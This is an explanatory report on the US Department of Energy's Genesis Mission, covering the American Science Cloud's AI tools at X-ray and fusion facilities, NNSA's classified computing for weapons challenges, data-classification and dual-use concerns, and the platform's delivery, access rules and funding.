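According to the June article, SLAC researchers recently demonstrated that AI models can predict when the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device like DIII-D, is becoming unstable, so that the controls can stabilize it automatically. The article does not name the device or give the warning time, the accuracy or the rate of false alarms, which matters because each false alarm could make the controls disturb a stable plasma.

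Ryan Coffee, who works on this at SLAC, argues that control becomes possible once decisions are much faster than the plasma's fluctuations. SLAC's best measured result is the chip that calculated a plasma's shape in 10 microseconds. The waves of 100 to 250 kilohertz that Chen and colleagues discuss complete a cycle in 4 to 10 microseconds, so the chip could not react within a single cycle. It would have plenty of time to respond to an instability that builds up over milliseconds. The 10 microseconds cover only the calculation, and the magnets or heating systems that correct the plasma also need time to act.

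### Catalysts and accelerators

SLAC leads ISAAC, a project on catalysts, the materials that speed up chemical reactions in industry. Evidence about a catalyst is usually scattered among X-ray and neutron measurements, theoretical calculations and published papers, and ISAAC's agents are meant to bring it together. Dimosthenis Sokaras, who leads the project, says the team can "now reason across the entire body of evidence at once". SLAC's article does not report a new catalyst or a comparison with chemists working without the agents.

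MOAT, the particle accelerator project, has shown more. Accelerators have so many parts that operators spend much of their time tuning them and tracing faults. For the 2026 conference, accelerator scientists at Berkeley Lab and SLAC prepared a system that advises operators during a run. It combines a dashboard, a chat page, AI agents and a digital twin of each machine. They applied it to LCLS and to BELLA, Berkeley Lab's laser-driven accelerator. ESnet's description includes no figures for time saved or beam quality.

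*Autonomous operation of the DIAG0 diagnostic line for 6D phase-space monitoring* (2026) describes related work at SLAC, an automatic check on the electron beam of the new LCLS accelerator. The "6D" refers to the electrons' positions and momenta in three directions each. After every set of measurements, software sends a file to SLAC's own computing cluster, S3DF, which reconstructs the shape of the electron bunch. This took about six minutes, which is quick enough to follow a slow drift but far too slow to correct individual pulses. The result looked similar to the measurements, and operators could use it to adjust the beam or predict its behaviour further along. S3DF is an AmSC partner, but the workflow as described doesn't need AmSC.

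### How much came from the AI, the computers and AmSC

Ptychography offers the best chance to separate these effects, because Zheng, Kamdin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction*, changed one thing at a time. The standard method starts with a guess at the sample and the beam, and calculates the pattern that the guess would produce at each spot:

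I = |F(P × O)|²

Here P is the beam, O is the part of the sample it hits, F is the Fourier transform (which turns the wave leaving the sample into the wave at the detector) and I is the brightness at the detector. The software compares I with the measured brightness, adjusts P and O to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times.

Zheng and colleagues trained a model on more than 7,000 old datasets from an ALS beamline. The model learned to turn the rough image that the standard reconstruction method produces after five rounds into an approximation of the image after 100. They use the model only once per reconstruction, and the standard method then continues from the improved image, so the final result still has to fit the measurements.

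On two test samples, this made the reconstruction 1.8 and 1.5 times as fast. In normal use, the time per view for a set of 74 views fell from 153 seconds to 41, which cut the total from just over three hours to about 50 minutes. Roughly half of this nearly fourfold gain comes from stopping sooner, which needs no AI. The beamline's default was to run 200 rounds even when the image had stopped improving earlier, and the new version stops after 50.

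Adding hardware helped more than the model did. With the standard method, going from one GPU to four made 100 rounds 2.7 times as fast. Gao, Karakuzu and colleagues at Brookhaven got real-time feedback without an AI model by running conventional ptychography software on GPUs near the instrument. Segmentation, however, needs the AI model, because a faster computer would not have saved the grapevine expert from labelling the vessels by hand.

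None of these gains came from AmSC. ModCon helped fund the work by Zheng and colleagues, and their method is in routine use, but it runs at the beamline through the ALS's own software. Dylan McReynolds of the ALS told Lee that his team could do all of it before. In his view, common tools help by making it easier for his team to share models and workflows with other facilities and to maintain the system.

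The earlier ALS pipeline supports his argument. Abramov and colleagues had to write separate code to start jobs at NERSC and at Argonne, and they list complex maintenance among the system's main limitations. Once, a burst of requests to delete old files hit a permission error, and the stuck jobs filled the queue. A common interface would not have prevented that error, but it could let a single fix serve several facilities. Nobody has yet published a figure for the staff time a common interface saves.

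The teams planned to use these common tools in the following demonstrations, according to ESnet's listing.

| Demonstration | AmSC services |
|---|---|
| Tomography at the ALS, SSRL and Argonne's Advanced Photon Source, from raw data to a labelled volume | IRI API, data catalogue, and a model catalogue that holds SAM 3 |
| Ptychography at LCLS and the Advanced Photon Source, with a neural network trained on the beam's shape | Data transfer, IRI API |
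| Questions to a language model about X-ray data at Brookhaven | IRI API, MLflow, inference service, data catalogue |
| Training on particle data from GlueX, then use of the trained model | IRI API, MLflow |

SYNAPS-I has also moved its file transfers from an outside company to AmSC's service and begun using AmSC's job scheduler to start reconstructions. The outside company was probably Globus, which also does the copying behind AmSC's service, so transfer speeds may not have changed much.

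McReynolds is most looking forward to "Inference as a Service", which would keep SYNAPS-I's models loaded on DOE computers. His team now has to reload them for each new dataset, so AmSC itself could save time here. Brookhaven's demonstration was to use an early inference service, but American Science Cloud's *AmSC Inference Engine* (2026), an entry in the project's product catalogue, contains only the word "Placeholder" and the status "TBD".

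The Advanced Photon Source is also moving its data analysis to AmSC. Parraga, Henke and colleagues (2026) report in *APS Transition to the American Science Cloud for X-ray Data Analysis* that the facility has built both the tomography and the ptychography demonstrations. In September, they still listed routine operation of the demonstrations as future work.

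## Which resources each challenge uses, and what is separate for nuclear weapons work

The trials so far involve a handful of instruments, but the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges have goals ranging from cheaper buildings to purer plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has a page on each challenge. It lists most of the data, computers and instruments under the heading "Justification", where DOE argues that it is well placed to do the work. These are resources DOE could offer, and a team may use only some of them.

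The table covers seven of the challenges. Entries marked "inferred" rest on other evidence, and DOE states the rest.

| Challenge | Data | Computing | Instruments and test sites | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy | No dataset named; inferred: plasma measurements such as DIII-D's | "Leadership-class" machines; inferred: Frontier and Aurora | US and foreign fusion devices; test stands for heat, fuel and radiation damage | Inferred: mainly research teams and partner companies |
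| Critical minerals | METALLIC and Critical Materials Innovation Hub datasets; geophysical data | None named | None named | Inferred: a mix of public and restricted files |
| Power grid | Utilities' records | "Computational facilities" | Test ranges at Idaho and the National Laboratory of the Rockies | Inferred: restricted, because utilities own the data |
| Materials with chosen properties | Materials databases and other large collections | Exascale computers; inferred: Frontier and Aurora | X-ray sources, neutron sources, nanoscience centres | Inferred: instruments open by application, much of the data held by individual teams |
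| Nuclear clean-up | Over 30 years of operating records | Equinox | Waste-processing plants at Savannah River | Inferred: restricted |
| Historic nuclear data | Eight decades of test results, reports, drawings and photographs | NNSA's secure computers | None named | Classified and unclassified |
| Weapons design and production | Past design and production records | High-performance computers on networks of several classifications | Inferred: weapons laboratories and plants | Several classification levels; inferred: mostly classified |

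Equinox is the only supercomputer DOE names in the document, and Argonne was still planning it in mid-2026. None of the 26 challenge descriptions mentions the American Science Cloud (AmSC), so any match between a challenge and AmSC's services is an inference.

DOE is most specific where the work depends on a particular facility or collection. It lists Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor and Oak Ridge's High Flux Isotope Reactor for nuclear power, and the Joint Genome Institute for biotechnology. Oil, gas and geothermal teams could draw on EDX Discover, the National Energy Technology Laboratory's collection of subsurface research. Water forecasters would use E3SM, DOE's computer model of the Earth system, along with DOE's measurements of air and land. DOE is vaguer about the challenge to unify physics "from quarks to the cosmos", which would train a model on particle collisions, nuclear decays and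 sky surveys. It names no experiment, though GlueX data, Fermilab's CMS files and Rubin's images would all fit.

Several challenges need data that DOE does not own, including the utilities' records and measurements from factories and from the owners of buildings and data centres. For microelectronics, DOE proposes federated learning, which would let companies help train a model without handing over their files. More computing power would not help much with these challenges if the companies refused to take part.

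### The seven national security challenges

Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven challenges focused on nuclear weapons and national security, the last seven in DOE's document. An eighth, on materials for "strategic deterrence", appears much earlier, among the civilian challenges, but it also relies on NNSA, DOE's weapons agency. This eighth challenge includes AI agents that would invent and test methods of purifying plutonium, then pass the best methods to scientists.

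The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts six challenges under national security. These include critical minerals but leave out some of NNSA's work, which the institute groups with basic science or cost reduction. A count of eight is the most useful for deciding which challenges depend on NNSA's computers and data.

Three of the seven challenges Scientific American describes are about detecting and tracing nuclear threats. DOE's emergency teams now interpret data from radiation detectors, environmental sensors, intelligence reports and simulations through manual review and with AI models that adapt poorly to new data. DOE wants a system that combines these sources and cuts the time between detection and response from days to hours. A second system would help forensic analysts trace nuclear material found after an attack or outside official control. It would compare the material's appearance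 and spectra with a library of samples of known origin. The third challenge is to stop nuclear material and know-how from spreading. Models would search satellite images, sensor readings, public sources and government records for suspicious activity.

Two more challenges depend on NNSA's past and present experiments. Its archive includes classified weapons tests and unclassified nuclear research, much of it only in handwritten notes, printed pages or photographs. Software would read the scanned text and drawings, work out an object's three-dimensional shape, and divide that shape into the small cells a simulation needs. Scientists could then compare the simulation with the recorded test result. Someone would have to check the reconstruction first, because a misread dimension on an old drawing could make the two disagree even if the simulation's physics were correct.

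New data come from experiments without a nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos's Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, X-ray machines make high-speed films of mock weapon materials as they implode. The tests are called hydrodynamic because solid metal flows like a liquid under such pressure. NNSA's test sites can run only a limited number of experiments, so DOE wants AI to schedule them, adjust them as they run and combine the measurements with simulations. SLAC's X-ray laser has almost the opposite problem, because it can take far more images than anyone could keep.

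The remaining two challenges are about production. In one, language models would search safety rules and draft safety analyses for hazardous plants, to cut planning and paperwork time by more than half. In the other, DOE would build a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a set of linked models of weapon designs and the factories that make them. The handover from the designers to the plants is slow, and the twin would let both sides test a change before anyone manufactures a part.

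DOE expects this to produce new weapons in a fraction of the usual time, which goes well beyond maintaining old ones. NNSA administrator Williams (2026) writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the agency also wants to design weapons beyond those in its current programme.

### NNSA's computers for classified work

NNSA has its own supercomputers, some for classified work and others for unclassified research.

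| System | Location | Type of work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | Classified | Running |
| Venado | Los Alamos | Classified | Running |
| Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud | Amazon Web Services | Classified | Launched June 2026 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Classified only | Planned for 2027–2028 |
| Tuolumne | Lawrence Livermore | Unclassified | Running |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Unclassified | Planned for 2027–2028 |

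Tuolumne is smaller than El Capitan but similar in design, and is in the same data centre, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Its peak speed is 289 petaflops (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary*). A Livermore scientist can therefore develop a program on Tuolumne, which is unclassified, and run it on classified data on El Capitan with fairly few changes.

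A supercomputer can also change from open to classified use. Salem (2024) reported in *Wrap up* that El Capitan would join the classified network in mid-March 2025. Venado moved the same year and now runs OpenAI's reasoning models for researchers at NNSA's laboratories, according to NNSA (2025). Vision should give Los Alamos a comparable machine for open research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Mission will do only classified work and will replace an older machine, Crossroads. The laboratory expects Mission to cut the time for the largest weapons simulations from months to days.

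The Amazon system is the most clearly tied to Genesis. NNSA (2026) says the system will hold the agency's first Genesis workloads and connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. In the system's name, "Secret" is the classification level, and "Restricted Data" is the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, not a level less sensitive than secret.

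NNSA plans to use this cloud for product development and engineering, and designers and manufacturers will share tools there. That suits it to the challenge on design and production, although NNSA has not said which challenges it will run first. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* quotes a spokesperson who described an earlier, smaller project with Amazon, the $10 million "Genesis Demonstrator", as a quick test of basic AI ideas in a classified cloud.

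### Whether AmSC serves the weapons work

Public evidence suggests that the American Science Cloud (AmSC) does not handle classified weapons work. Inder Monga, its deputy leader, calls it the infrastructure layer "for open science" in Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). The project told early users that AmSC would support data from "open to sensitive", in separate secure areas, and did not mention classified data. "Sensitive" covers material such as medical records and company secrets, which laboratories can keep on protected but unclassified systems.

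The American Science Cloud's *AmSC January Webinar Part2 Slides* lists a science council with members from six laboratories, none of which belongs to NNSA. AmSC's latest guidance limits access to approved teams from DOE's 2026 call for research proposals. Six DOE offices issued that call, and NNSA was not one of them. Its topics included fusion, critical materials and biotechnology, but not weapons.

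The wider Genesis platform does include NNSA. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *About the Genesis Mission*, the platform's data team prepares both DOE's and NNSA's data, and the platform is also meant to connect their experiments and production sites. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes planned software for "open, restricted, and classified environments". Grisham's list of the mission's technical leaders shows that Sarp Oral, AmSC's chief technology officer, leads the infrastructure team with Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, a weapons laboratory.

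The most likely arrangement is that the two sides share designs and software but run separate installations. For example, NNSA could run its own copy of a catalogue program on a classified network, with its own users and datasets. Exchange Monitor's *Gil* (2026) reports that NNSA will combine shared AI infrastructure with research for its own missions, which would be consistent with this. But no public source lists any AmSC software that NNSA has installed for classified work.

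The weapons laboratories also do civilian research. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 Genesis projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*). Livermore leads another ten and has joined 19 more (Tri-Valley CAREs, *Project Genesis at LLNL*). Researchers on these projects could use AmSC, with approval, for the same reasons as Argonne researchers. Some data for the security challenges, such as old unclassified reports and public satellite images, could also go on AmSC, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

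### What can cross between open and classified systems

Classified computers at the weapons laboratories have an "air gap", meaning no network connection to the outside. Users therefore cannot log in to them through AmSC, and agents on AmSC cannot send them requests.

The laboratories can still bring in outside software. Williams describes how they licensed a commercial AI model with guardrails set for national security work and loaded it onto their classified machines. Only the US government can see the model's answers. Scientists used it to help design Aires Tide, a 3D-printed test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. In May 2026 they dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful flight tests.

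Aires Tide is good evidence that a commercial model can do useful work behind an air gap, but it doesn't show that the open and classified parts of Genesis work together, because the named computers, El Capitan and Venado, both belong to NNSA. A test vehicle is also much simpler to approve than a warhead.

In general, open data, published papers and software can move to the classified side after security checks. Moving a file the other way is harder because an authorised reviewer must first decide that it contains nothing classified. A reviewer can read a report or inspect a graph, but cannot read the billions of numbers in an AI model. A model trained on weapons data might repeat some of that data in its answers, so it would be safest to keep the whole model on the classified side. The open version would then not benefit from that training.

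Slides by Grisham, who co-leads the Genesis data team, divide the data system into green, yellow and red "security fabrics". The slides do not define the colours, which probably correspond to open, restricted and classified. Grisham wants work to flow between the fabrics and lists security standards for this among the challenges ahead. One open question is whether an AI agent should have the same access as the person who started it.

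The emergency-response challenge shows why this is difficult. An AI system might combine a public weather forecast, a city's radiation readings and a secret intelligence report. The combined assessment would normally be at least as secret as the report, so a local fire chief without a clearance could not read it. DOE would need a quick way to produce a version without the secret parts. In its description of the challenge, DOE calls for rules on data of different classifications but does not specify them.

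### When harmless datasets become sensitive

The mosaic effects that AmSC's access labels cannot prevent could also expose weapons work. In a hypothetical case, one unclassified file lists a plant's electricity use, another lists its staff shifts and a third lists its deliveries of packing material. Together, the files might show how many weapon parts the plant makes in a month.

As a catalogue grows, it soon has too many combinations of datasets to check in advance. A catalogue with 100 datasets has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. With 1,000 datasets, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most would be harmless or meaningless, but a security officer could not tell which without some way to narrow the search.

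The risk will grow with the platform. More than 15 federal agencies are due to contribute specialised datasets, awards or facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Grisham suggests that the platform could store every "thought" and response its agents produce, so that later models can learn from them. A stored response that combines three datasets could be more sensitive than any one of them, and it would need its own label.

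DOE could limit which datasets a project can search together, or check an agent's answers before releasing them. Limiting searches could block the unexpected connections between fields that the platform is supposed to find. Checking answers requires a reviewer or program that can recognise a secret, and a program containing enough weapons information to do this may itself have to be classified.

### Concerns about dual use and trust in AI

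Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that the civilian challenges are more closely tied to national security than they appear. Much of the science is "dual use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Particle accelerators, for example, can help show how particles behave inside a weapon. Sokhansanj's most worrying example is synthetic biology, where faster research could produce instructions for a biological weapon.

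Classification does little to address this, because such a result could come from an open project on an open computer. By the time anyone recognised the danger, the data and the model might already be in a shared catalogue. DOE lists biosecurity among the benefits of its biotechnology challenge, but describes no check for dangerous results. Sokhansanj suggests using some of Genesis's resources for countermeasures, and for cybersecurity to protect secrets and breakthroughs from hackers.

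Herbert Lin, who studies international security at Stanford University, is less alarmed about using AI in weapons research. He calls it "just another way of doing computers", which weapons scientists have used for decades, and says nobody is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons. Williams likewise writes that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, and that AI can support human experts but never replace them.

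Lin worries that people may treat AI as an oracle, especially when they assess an actual or possible attack. The search for nuclear smuggling illustrates the risk. Suppose a model examines a million shipments, of which ten are illegal. If it catches 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine will be real. An official who trusted every alarm would be wrong more than 99% of the time, even though the model classified 99.9% of shipments correctly.

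DOE's descriptions include some good protections against this, including confidence scores, tests by people who try to make the system fail, and records of human approval. But DOE also wants to strengthen deterrence by "embedding AI into critical decision loops", and to trace nuclear material fast enough to support swift retaliation. Speed leaves less time for a second laboratory to check a result. A confidence score may also be unreliable for a real attack, because analysts have very few past cases to test it against.

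Williams also responds to fears of an arms race by arguing that the United States is competing on capabilities rather than numbers of weapons, and that the ability to build tailored weapons quickly will discourage rivals from seeking an advantage. But a rival could instead speed up its own programme because it cannot see how far the American work has progressed. Williams offers no evidence to show which reaction is more likely.

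### One platform or a shorter list

The Institute for Progress objects instead that Genesis is trying to do too much. It notes that the Manhattan Project, to which President Trump compared the mission, had one goal rather than 26. DOE's call for research proposals added to the confusion by listing 21 priority areas that only partly match the challenges.

The institute wants DOE to decide whether its priority is the challenges or the platform, because the two need different resources. The clean-up challenge needs one laboratory's expertise and records, plus one supercomputer. A general platform for materials science would need data, computers and robotic laboratories at many sites to work together. The institute argues that doing both at once will be hard without more resources.

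If DOE shortens the list, the institute would keep work that the government is best placed to do, including basic science, classified research and coordination of the electricity grid. It is more doubtful about areas where companies are moving quickly, such as robot-run laboratories. By this test, there is a stronger case for keeping the weapons challenges than some of the civilian ones.

DOE argues for a single platform on the grounds that what is built for one challenge can be used for others. DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) describes the challenges as "stress tests" for the platform, with common standards and schedules across DOE and NNSA. Darío Gil, the mission's director, speaks of linking facilities, data and computing into "one closed-loop system".

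The argument works well for some software. Designers of civilian reactors and managers of weapons plants both need a program that can search safety regulations, draft an analysis and show which rule supports each statement. DOE could develop the program once and install it in both places. Williams argues a related point in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026), that agencies which set up silos will fall behind industry.

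Sharing saves much less on data and hardware. NNSA still needs separate computers, cleared staff and its own security approvals, and teams doing unclassified work cannot train models on NNSA's records. "One platform" is therefore a reasonable name for a common design, but it is misleading if it suggests that all 26 challenges will use the same data.

The institute also wants measurable targets, which some challenges already have. DOE aims to speed up grid decisions by a factor of 20 to 100 and to improve cost and reliability by at least 10%. Outsiders could check much of that against utilities' records, but they could not do the same for a faster weapons design. The institute suggests that DOE could report weapons results to members of Congress in classified briefings.

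## What has been delivered, who can use it and who pays

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) started on 1 October 2025 with a 12-month schedule. In its November 2025 webinar, ORNL set targets for months three, six and nine. By January 2026, it had added a month-12 target of a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can put to real use.

| Due in 2026 | Target | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
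| 1 January | One login for several supercomputer sites; a working API and Python client to find datasets and run workflows | Mostly met by 20 January, but the job commands were placeholders |
| 1 April | Two or three research teams find data in the catalogue, transfer them and adapt a model on Frontier, Perlmutter or Aurora | Trials of parts of the sequence; no published case of the whole |
| 1 July | An early agent system finds data, then trains and uses models across DOE and commercial machines | An agent trained a model at one site in April; agent workflows were still inactive in the Model Access Gateway (MAG) in October |
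| 1 October | A "pre-production" environment that joins partners and commercial clouds, with data services, agents, large-scale training and simulation | Many working parts; no public announcement that the product is complete |

In January the login accepted accounts from only two institutions, ESnet and Oak Ridge's computing centre. The Python client could list datasets and add a new one to the catalogue. But the dashboard, where users would eventually find every service, was only a design with no working functions.

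There is less evidence that the April target was met. The hackathon that month used Polaris, which is not one of the three named machines, and a standard set of test images, so nobody needed to search the catalogue. Lee reports that the SYNAPS-I imaging team demonstrated its work with the platform at an exhibition in May. MAIQMag, the quantum magnets project, has used the catalogue to find training data. No published account describes one team finding data, transferring it and training a model on it.

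The July target was a single system that would combine the catalogue search from January's demonstration with the model training from the April hackathon, and would also choose among laboratory and commercial computers.

By October, access to AI models had advanced the most, from a prototype to a service that approved teams could use. AmSC was still evaluating ClearML, a tool for managing AI experiments, in January, but Childers listed it as available in May. AmSC may have linked more parts of the platform internally than it has made public, but outside teams did not yet have the environment described in the October target.

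Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, offered Congress some broader measures of success in December 2025. Zhang lists them as AI computing capacity, the size and AI-readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. A year later, Gil said that a "huge amount of effort" was still necessary on the datasets, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

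### The July demonstration

In February 2026 Gil promised a minimum viable product of the wider Genesis platform within the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). DOE presented the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July. The agenda from ORAU, a university consortium, listed a 15-minute "Platform Demo" by Brian Spears, the mission's technical director.

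After several delays and false starts, the audience saw a recorded video of the platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that this slightly disappointed some people, while others were glad to see anything of an unfinished project. Jens Dilling, the director of Jefferson Lab, called it very impressive. Dilling had never seen the platform before, although Jefferson Lab staff had built some of its components.

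In the video, a user picks a model, creates a key and starts work, with "no waiting on procurement". The narration also covers simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that users can connect themselves. Georgia Tourassi, AmSC's director, said Spears had particularly emphasized the single login, which had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

A recording can show what the developers intend and, if it is genuine, that the steps worked at least once, but not how often they fail, how well the system handles hundreds of teams, or whether a newcomer could follow them without help. The part about models has proved the most accurate, since approved teams could do this by October. "No waiting" was true only of buying a subscription, because the teams first had to get several approvals. Johney Green, director of the Savannah River laboratory, looked forward to using the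 platform "as it emerges", which is probably a better description of its state in July.

### The executive order's deadlines

DOE only had to try to demonstrate an initial operating capability on one challenge by 21 August, so it is hard to say that it missed the deadline. The video came 30 days earlier, and DOE may count it as the demonstration. But FedScoop describes a tour of a general platform, not a result on a particular challenge, and DOE has not publicly declared that the capability exists. The Data Foundation's *The Genesis Mission Forum* (2026) calls the August event a "full-capacity demonstration", which is much more than the order required.

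The first annual report was due on 24 November. It goes to the president, and the order does not require the Department of Energy (DOE) to publish it, so DOE may have delivered it on time even though no public copy had appeared by early December. A month before the deadline, DOE's list of Genesis documents did not include the report. On 3 December, DOE's Genesis page carried a notice about the mission's first year but still described the platform as something the mission "is building".

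### Who can get in

On the day of the demonstration, DOE also announced the winners of its first call for Genesis projects. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives these numbers.

| Type of institution | Awards led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
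| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| **Total** | **278** | **342** |

DOE said the winners "will gain access" to the Genesis platform, including agent software, AI models and supercomputers. AmSC gives access to projects, so GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) is misleading when it describes this as access for 342 organisations. A chemist does not get access just because their university takes part in an award for reactor design.

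The rules were tighter still in September and October. The American Science Cloud limited access to Phase I teams, the small teams in the call, and only to those with approval for MAG. A team had to go through these steps:

1. It completes negotiations with DOE. Selection in July did not commit DOE to pay, and DOE can still withdraw.
2. The principal investigator fills in a questionnaire about the resources the team will need.
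3. The team receives confirmation of an "exploratory" project on MAG, and AmSC sends instructions.
4. The team sets up its accounts and project in the myAmSC portal.

The American Science Cloud guide promises Phase I projects access to the gateway but does not mention supercomputer time, which is less than DOE announced in July. The promise does not cover the larger Phase II teams, though some of them grew out of ModCon's early projects, and their members at the laboratories may already have access as early users.

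Phase I teams have little time to wait. They receive $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) told applicants to plan for July 2026 to March 2027. Most must have started later, since DOE only chose them on 22 July. A team that started on 1 August would have used a third of its time by the end of October, when the gateway's agent workflows were still inactive. After six months DOE decides whether each project can compete for Phase II. It expects only a small fraction to win. The other projects will end, and their teams will presumably lose access to AmSC.

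**Other academics** cannot apply for AmSC on their own. They can join a team that has an award, or enter the second competition that DOE plans for fiscal year 2027. A US university can lead a team, and the lead scientist doesn't have to be a US citizen. But a Phase I team needs partners from at least two of three groups (DOE laboratories and user facilities, industry, and universities or nonprofits), so a university group has to find a laboratory or company first.

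**Companies** can lead teams too, but they must pay at least 20% of the cost of their research and at least half the cost of demonstrations and commercial applications. DOE expected the companies on a team to receive a combined total of no more than a fifth of the team's requested budget. Applicants do not have to join the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November, and winning an award does not make them members. The published access rules provide no way for consortium members without an award to use AmSC.

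Foreign institutions can join a team but not lead it. For them to receive money through a US partner, the team must show that nobody in the United States has the same skills or resources. Japan has a separate agreement. The Potomac Officers Club reports that DOE and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion research effort in June, with joint teams and a first project on robotic laboratories. AmSC's guides don't describe a separate route for Japanese researchers.

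There is no public sign of a wider opening since October. The Department of Energy reported in the autumn that more than 450 people had attended a Genesis hackathon, where they began connecting their work to the platform. DOE has not published how many teams use AmSC.

### Where the money came from

DOE announced its first Genesis awards, totaling more than $320 million, in December 2025. AmSC received $40 million, shared among four laboratories, and ModCon received $30 million, for a combined share of about 22%. According to DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the rest went to 14 projects on robotics and automation and 37 on scientific data and models.

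AmSC's share is small for a project that has to connect laboratories across the country. According to ANS's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, the largest award in the July 2026 round was $60 million over three years for Prometheus, an Idaho National Laboratory project that aims to halve the time and cost of building and running reactors.

| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Is it new money? |
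|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $150 million | Data, models and the science cloud | Yes, from the 2025 budget law |
| July 2025 | $115 million | AI at NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency | Yes, from the same law |
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | AmSC, ModCon and research awards | Partly; includes money from the law |
| March 2026 | $293.76 million | First call for Genesis projects | Largely no; from DOE's funds for 2026 and earlier years |
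| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Awards, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies | Unclear |

Most of the funding for the December awards and the call comes from DOE's regular budget or from funds that laboratories set aside for research they choose themselves, according to the Institute for Progress's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. The two rounds total about $614 million, so even if DOE had spent all $265 million from the 2025 law on them, more than half would have had to come from elsewhere. DOE opened the competitions for some of the December awards in 2024, before Genesis existed.

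DOE had allocated $250 million by July, and in October it announced 12 Phase II awards worth another $159 million. The total of $409 million exceeds the $293.76 million available under the call. The likely explanation is that Phase II awards last three years and DOE is counting money that Congress has not yet approved. Spread evenly over the three years, the 12 awards would cost $53 million in the first year. DOE also says it has 297 projects, although the 278 from July and the 18 from October add up to 296.

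The $5 billion is even harder to interpret because it includes money from outside DOE. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the Department of Defense was on track to commit over $200 million for 2026 and over $1.3 billion later, which would be about 30% of the total. The other agencies also brought their own problems to solve, and GovCIO Media counts 33 challenges, up from DOE's original 26. The $5 billion is not a budget for AmSC, and neither are the companies' pledges, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

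### The 2027 budget

The government's 2027 financial year began on 1 October 2026, just as AmSC's first 12 months ended. In April, the Trump administration had asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate Genesis work. It proposed to fund this by repurposing money already provided under the 2021 infrastructure law.

The request included supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge but no funding for AmSC, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). This is odd because DOE calls AmSC a cornerstone of the platform. But the administration had not yet published detailed figures for each programme, so AmSC's money could have been part of a larger item.

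The same request would cut the Office of Science by 13%. AIP reports proposed cuts of 20% to basic energy sciences, which pays for the X-ray sources, and 9% each to high-energy physics and nuclear physics. Most of the cuts would fall on research, and many of these programmes would get small increases elsewhere. DOE could therefore have more computers for scientific data but fewer scientists to produce and explain it.

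Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request. In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices. Congress had not agreed on a final figure by early December, and DOE was running on a temporary extension of its 2026 funding, due to expire on 11 December. AmSC's second-year budget is not public. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that persuading Congress was the top priority.

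### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

When DOE reorganised in November 2025, before making its first Genesis awards, Cho reported scientists' fears that new offices would take over parts of the Office of Science and leave it with whatever did not fit elsewhere. By the time of the 2027 budget request, DOE had announced no plans to move any of its programmes.

At a House hearing that December, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, said the administration's grant cancellations, staff dismissals and proposed budget cuts would harm Genesis itself, because it depends on the department's scientists.

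In spring 2026, critics began to complain that DOE was moving research money into Genesis. Almeida (2026) reports on Granted, a grant-services website, that nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady, so Almeida blames transfers within DOE. Griffin (2026), in *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* on the same website, claims that nearly 10% of the office's $8.4 billion budget went to Genesis grants.

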